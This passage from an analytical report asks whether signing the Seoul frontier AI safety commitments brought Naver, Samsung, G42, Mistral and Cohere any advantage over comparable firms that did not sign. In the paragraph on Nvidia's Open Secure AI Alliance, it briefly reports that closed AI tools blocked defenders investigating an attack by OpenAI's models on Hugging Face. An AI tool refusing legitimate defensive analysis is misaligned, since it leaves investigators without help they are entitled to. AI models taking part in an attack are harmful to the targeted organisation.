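Law has largely replaced the Seoul pledge for Mistral, at least for its biggest models. The exception is the promise to publish, which the EU code does not enforce.

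Naver rebuilt its 2026 framework partly around the high-impact category in South Korea's AI Basic Act. But for Naver and Samsung, the Act leaves out almost everything the Seoul commitments were for, because their models are too small. If Naver built a dangerous cybersecurity model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the Act's safety duty would not apply, and only the company's voluntary promise could prevent its release.

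### Naver in Geneva and Pangyo

Naver has done more than the other five firms to tell international audiences about its safety work. On 5 December 2024 one of its lawyers, Park Woo Chul, spoke at the UN office in Geneva, at an event on human rights and new technology organised by Seoul National University's AI policy group with the Universal Rights Group, a think tank, and South Korea's diplomatic mission. He described how Naver has reviewed new services for ethical problems since 2022. Staff planning a service discuss it with the reviewers from the start because, as Park put it, principles become platitudes if nobody understands how the work is done.

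Naver was a case study for a report by the university group, with which it had long worked, and the Korean state helped host the event. Naver was the example of good Korean practice, and there is no sign that it asked anyone to change a rule. This fits the national champion explanation better than the voice explanation.

In the same announcement, Naver (2024) claimed a larger part in three other projects. It said it had given technical expertise to a UN report on AI safety, without naming the report or describing its contribution. It also said it had helped develop safety benchmarks at MLCommons, a consortium that designs standard tests for AI, and in July 2024 had become the first Korean member of C2PA, a coalition that develops a technical standard for recording where an image or video came from. The benchmarks are the most promising of these because other developers may use them, but all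 three claims come from Naver itself.

At home, Naver joined the consortium of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in Pangyo in November 2024 with 24 initial members. The Korea Times quoted its head, Kim Myuhng-joo, as saying the institute would help Korean companies reduce risks that could hurt their competitiveness "rather than working as a regulatory body". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, the members' tasks include research on how to respond to international safety norms. The institute's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* outlines a possible arrangement in which the consortium would advise the government and contribute its research to the international network of safety institutes.

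This arrangement gives Naver a way to influence international rules because its government joined the network. G42 and TII had no such way in May 2024, when the UAE stayed out of the plan. However, the institute presents the arrangement as a proposal, and no text from the network is known to contain an idea from Naver.

Naver's choice of partners has become more domestic. In 2024 it named the Frontier Model Forum and the OECD among them. It has not joined the Forum or filed a Hiroshima report with the OECD, although a company can work with either in other ways. In its 2026 framework it named the Korean safety institute and the country's telecommunications standards association. The change is partly because the institute did not exist when Naver published its first framework. The rest is to be expected now that Naver is subject to a Korean law, and it weakens the idea that Naver signed to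 influence rules abroad.

There is even less evidence of Samsung's involvement. Its November 2024 report to the science ministry was about the Seoul business pledge. Asia Business Daily noted that LG AI Research and SK Telecom also reported, though neither had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

### G42's foundation and Nvidia's alliance

G42's main effort to shape practice elsewhere is the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which it set up with Microsoft and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi in February 2025. The founders want it to promote standards and good practice for responsible AI in the Middle East and the Global South. Few governments in those regions have the staff to write their own guidance, so a foundation with money and engineers could have some influence there.

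The foundation's independence is open to question because two of its three founders are companies whose products the standards would cover, and the third is a university that the Abu Dhabi government created. Microsoft has also cited the foundation when defending its own spending in the UAE. A foundation can both spread good practice and reassure Washington, so its existence does not show which of those aims better explains the decision to sign.

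In July 2026 G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that Nvidia formed to promote open models for cybersecurity. The National (2026) counted at least 37 other companies in the alliance, including IBM, Cisco and Salesforce. Nvidia argued for the alliance by citing an attack that month by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. Closed AI tools could not tell defenders from attackers and blocked the investigation, so Hugging Face used an open model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

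The argument is a good one for defenders, although attackers can download the same models. It probably mattered more to G42 that Nvidia, whose chips it needs, was behind the alliance. GLM comes from Zhipu, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments.

### Looking for a rule that one of them changed

A firm's influence would be easiest to see where it made a specific request that rule-makers had to decide on. Two of the six firms made such requests in public, and neither got all it wanted.

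Naver's Ha Jung-woo had wanted narrower laws than the comprehensive act that South Korea's parliament passed in December 2024. The act's industrial provisions, small fines and very high threshold may have partly satisfied him, but many Korean companies wanted these, so there is little basis for crediting Naver. Ha's later post in the presidential office gave Naver's ideas far more influence than signing the Seoul commitments had.

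In July 2025 Mensch joined more than 40 other European executives in an open letter that asked the EU to pause the AI Act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models. The general-purpose rules took effect on schedule a month later, and Mistral signed the code. The EU later postponed its requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. Much larger companies had also signed the letter, and several governments were pressing for a delay, so Mistral's influence on that decision is impossible to measure.

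The firms' influence on the EU code is harder to judge because the published drafts do not show who asked for what. Independent experts drafted the code over nearly a year, with comments from hundreds of participants and separate workshops for model developers. Its easier terms for open models suit Mistral well, but they also suit Meta, academics and small companies that build on downloadable models. Mistral's clearest success, the AI Act compromise of December 2023, came five months before Seoul, and Mistral owed it to the French government.

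The non-profits that advised G42 on its framework influenced the company, rather than the other way around. Cohere's view that everyday harms deserve more attention than catastrophes resembles the New Delhi commitments, but India had its own reasons for focusing on jobs and languages rather than bioweapons.

Mistral and Cohere now have a formal place on a taskforce of EU code signatories. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which discusses how companies should apply the code. As Mistral's newer models come under the code's safety chapter, the company will have practical questions to raise there about thresholds and open release. Meta signed the Seoul commitments but has no place on the taskforce because it did not sign the EU code.

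## Comparable firms that did not sign

If signing the Seoul commitments brought benefits that only signatories could get, similar firms that did not sign should have done worse afterwards. Mistral and Cohere got their places on the EU taskforce by signing the EU code, so a company that did not sign in Seoul could get one too. Signatories and similar non-signatories are also worth comparing on state money, American chips and foreign partners.

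Nobody has published a list of the companies that Britain and South Korea approached, so a company missing from the sixteen signatories may have refused or may never have been asked. The hosts also wanted prominent names, so signatories would probably have done somewhat better than outsiders even if the pledge had no effect. Finding no difference between the two groups is therefore stronger evidence about the pledge's effect than finding that signatories did better.

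### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

South Korea is the best place to look, because several large Korean companies signed a weaker pledge the next day. On 22 May 2024 the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge together with company representatives at the AI Global Forum, a side event of the summit, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) reproduces the text and the list of fourteen companies. Eight of them had also signed the frontier commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. The other six were two American software companies, Adobe and Salesforce, and four Korean ones:

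- LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the LG conglomerate
- SK Telecom, the phone operator of the SK group
- KT, another phone operator
- Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app

The two pledges overlap on testing and watermarks. In the business pledge, companies promise "robust internal governance and risk management policies" that find weaknesses, feed test results back into development and monitor incidents. But they do not have to decide which risks would be intolerable, publish a framework or meet a deadline, and they do not promise to halt. If LG found that a new model gave real help with a cyberattack, it would have to take the result into account but could still release the model with whatever safeguards it thought sufficient.

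Much of the rest of the business pledge concerns the economy. The companies promise internships, help for small businesses and AI services for vulnerable people. They also commit to "sustaining our investment" in state-of-the-art models, which fits poorly with a promise to stop building some of them. The business pledge is broader in scope because it covers AI models in general, including ordinary customer-service chatbots, while the frontier commitments cover only frontier models.

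In one clause of their pledge, the companies "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the G7's Hiroshima code and a United Nations resolution, and say they will develop AI in line with these initiatives. The drafters probably mentioned the frontier commitments out of courtesy, though a strict reader could argue that LG and SK Telecom indirectly accepted them. METR does not list either company among those required to publish a framework.

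The national champion explanation for Naver and Samsung is weaker because Korean companies could sign an easier business pledge. A company that only wanted to please the Korean government could have signed only that pledge, as four others did. Naver and Samsung signed both, perhaps because the hosts wanted the best-known Korean companies on the international list.

### Were the Korean firms invited?

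No public source shows that any of the four received or refused an invitation to sign the frontier commitments. LG AI Research and SK Telecom at least had the opportunity to discuss them. Both are on the UK government's list of participants, and The Asia Business Daily names them in the ministers' session alongside Samsung, OpenAI and Google. Kakao and KT are not on the participants' list.

The frontier list also stayed open until just before the Paris deadline, so LG had almost nine months to ask to join. It may not have wanted to, or may not have known that it could. Without evidence that LG was invited, its absence is weak evidence of how it judged the frontier commitments, and what happened to the company afterwards is more useful.

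### State support and foreign partners in South Korea

| Firm | Frontier commitments | Sovereign model competition | Other support and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Signed | Eliminated in first round | Share of state chip purchase; cybersecurity project; Nvidia |
| Samsung | Signed | Led no team | OpenAI's Stargate |
| LG AI Research | Not signed | Passed two rounds | UNESCO |
| SK Telecom | Not signed | Passed two rounds | Nvidia; its group joined Stargate |
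| Kakao | Not signed | Missed the shortlist | Share of state chip purchase; OpenAI |
| KT | Not signed | Missed the shortlist | Microsoft |

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, which did not sign the frontier commitments, remain in the competition that eliminated Naver in January 2026. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that they passed a second evaluation in August. The government promised each about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of the year, up from 768. Renting that many for six months costs about 40 billion won (roughly US$30 million) per team, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). The ministry plans to choose two finalists early in 2027.

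The ministry praised LG, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, for managing its model's risks and for its plans to work with international organisations. A government rewarding the commitments would look for roughly the same qualities. They can't have counted for much in the result, though, because the experts' assessment was worth 35 points out of 100 and only 2.4 points separated the best team from the worst.

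Not all companies outside the frontier commitments did well. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that Kakao failed to make the initial shortlist and, like Naver, declined to try again. But Kakao benefited from another programme. According to the OECD, the government announced in July 2025 that it would spend about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 advanced chips and distribute them across the cloud services of Naver, Kakao and NHN Cloud. Naver had signed both Seoul pledges, Kakao only the business pledge, and NHN Cloud neither.

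The signatories show no advantage in foreign partnerships either. Guests at the AI summit President Lee Jae-myung hosted in San Francisco in July 2026 included the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, according to GDN Online's *South Korea unveils its AI ambition in US*. Cherney and Yang reported that Nvidia and SK announced an initiative there worth more than $500 billion, including a 2-gigawatt data centre that SK Telecom plans to build. Nvidia's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* lists both Naver and SK Telecom as partners. Naver's own project with Nvidia, announced the same month, is a good deal for a company of its size, but SK's is much larger.

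SK probably succeeded because its sister company SK Hynix makes the fast memory that Nvidia's chips need. The July initiative covers memory as well as data centres. Signing the frontier commitments could not have made up for the lack of such a product. SK's absence from the signatories did not deter even the developers most closely associated with safety. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann spoke at SK's AI conference in November 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *35,000 Attend SK AI Summit... Emerges as a 'Global AI Platform'* (2025).

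LG best shows that a Korean company did not need to sign the frontier commitments to have a voice abroad. In February 2024 it was the only Korean company at a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Slovenia, and it joined UNESCO's business council, whose members include Microsoft and Salesforce (LG's *‘유네스코 AI 윤리 글로벌 포럼’에 국내 기업 유일 참가* (2024)). On 22 May, during the Seoul summit, it signed an agreement with UNESCO to develop a free online course in AI ethics. It planned to present interim results at the Paris summit (LG, 2024). Neither the course nor Naver's appearances abroad dealt with risk thresholds.

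LG also became as close to the Korean government as Naver was. Bae Kyung-hoon, who headed LG AI Research at the time of the UNESCO ceremony, became science minister in July 2025, around the time that Ha Jung-woo of Naver joined the presidential office. LG's later success came in a competition run by Bae's ministry, which makes the comparison less reliable, although the scores came from benchmarks, outside experts and users.

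In South Korea, signing was therefore not associated with state support or foreign partnerships. With two signatories and four non-signatories, a small benefit from signing could easily go unnoticed, especially as Samsung is far larger than the other firms and had little need for one. A large benefit should have been visible in Naver's case, but none was.

### G42 and Humain

Humain could not have signed in Seoul because Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, PIF, launched it in May 2025, a year after the summit. Like G42, it is backed by a state fund, and its business is very similar, with data centres, cloud computing and an Arabic language model called ALLaM. The Saudi government attended the summit, but no Saudi company is on the list of participants. Saudi Aramco was one possible candidate. It had a model about as large as Mistral's and later agreed to buy a minority stake in Humain.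 It is not known whether the hosts approached Aramco.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 and Humain, which was then six months old. G42 had already signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework, dropped its Chinese suppliers and accepted Microsoft's security conditions, yet both companies received the same allowance. The department linked the approvals to US AI partnerships with the Emirati and Saudi governments. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that the announcement came while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Donald Trump.

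The comparison suggests that by late 2025 the relationship between governments mattered more than anything G42 or Humain had done, including G42's pledge and its largest sacrifices. G42 may have shown Washington how a Gulf company could be made acceptable, and Humain may have benefited from that example. But officials could have learned from G42 only how to secure a data centre, which did not require a safety framework.

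G42 has since moved ahead. The UAE's new export status lets it import advanced chips without a licence until April 2027, and Saudi Arabia has no such status. But G42 would have benefited whether or not it had signed the pledge, because the reasons BIS gave all concerned the country, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026).

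Humain seems to have drawn the same conclusion, and is copying G42's approach to ownership but not its safety framework. In *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), Mohammed Soliman argues that Humain and G42 are seeking outside investors partly to stay within the American AI system, and that Humain is preparing for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". Humain wants to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

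Humain has made no known pledge comparable to the Seoul commitments. It is not among the companies that METR lists or the eleven that signed in New Delhi. The Saudi state has been more active. Its data and AI authority published a national guide to managing AI risks in April 2026, described in Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI Risk Management Framework means for organisations*. The authority also helped prepare the International AI Safety Report for a second year, according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Humain may follow the guide, but doing so would not commit it to setting its own thresholds or halting a model.

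Humain has not signed the commitments, but this has not deterred its partners, which include xAI and Amazon's cloud business. Both xAI and Amazon signed in Seoul. In October 2026 Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

Timing weakens the comparison with Humain, which did not exist in 2024. A pledge would have been most useful to G42 that year, because the Biden administration cared more about AI safety than its successor did. But G42 got no licences of its own in that period, so the Gulf comparison still shows no gain in chip access from signing.

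### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Europe is the only region where the signatory clearly did better than the comparable firm that did not sign. Aleph Alpha, Mistral's German ally in the dispute over the AI Act, had attended the Bletchley summit but is not on the Seoul participants' list, although the German government took part. It is not known whether Aleph Alpha was invited.

In late 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million, though part of that was research and licensing commitments. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that in September 2024 the company gave up competing to build ever larger language models and turned to software that could run other developers' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. He lost his job as chief executive a year later, and in April 2026 Cohere agreed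 to buy the company.

Mistral grew into Europe's most valuable AI developer, but it was already ahead when it signed, with a model near the frontier and Microsoft as a partner. The hosts probably wanted Mistral for the same reasons investors did. Mistral never published a framework, so any benefit from signing would have had to come from its name on the list alone. Aleph Alpha retreated only four months after Seoul, too soon for not signing to have hurt it, and Andrulis attributed the retreat to the economics of building models.

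Both companies had state support, so that did not separate them either. Aleph Alpha kept its contracts with the German digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, which a source cited by The Decoder called a major attraction for Cohere. The German government promised to be an anchor customer of the merged company. CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* reported that the German and Canadian digital ministers were due to appear at the announcement. Canada's minister, Evan Solomon, talked about giving governments and businesses an alternative to the dominant American suppliers. Cohere's signing of the Seoul commitments does not seem to have come up.

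Aleph Alpha could also take part in rule-making without having signed in Seoul, and it signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, as Mistral did. Mistral, which did sign in Seoul, had more commercial success in Europe, but comparing two companies is not enough to show that signing helped, and the order of events suggests that Mistral's strength came first.

The signatories received scrutiny that the outsiders did not. SaferAI graded only companies that had published frameworks, all of them signatories, so G42 could come third in a ranking that did not include Humain. Specialists noticed this ranking, though there is no sign that a customer or licensing official did. The scrutiny reflected badly on Mistral and TII, because METR lists their promised frameworks as missing. LG, Humain and Aleph Alpha avoided this criticism because they had never promised a framework.
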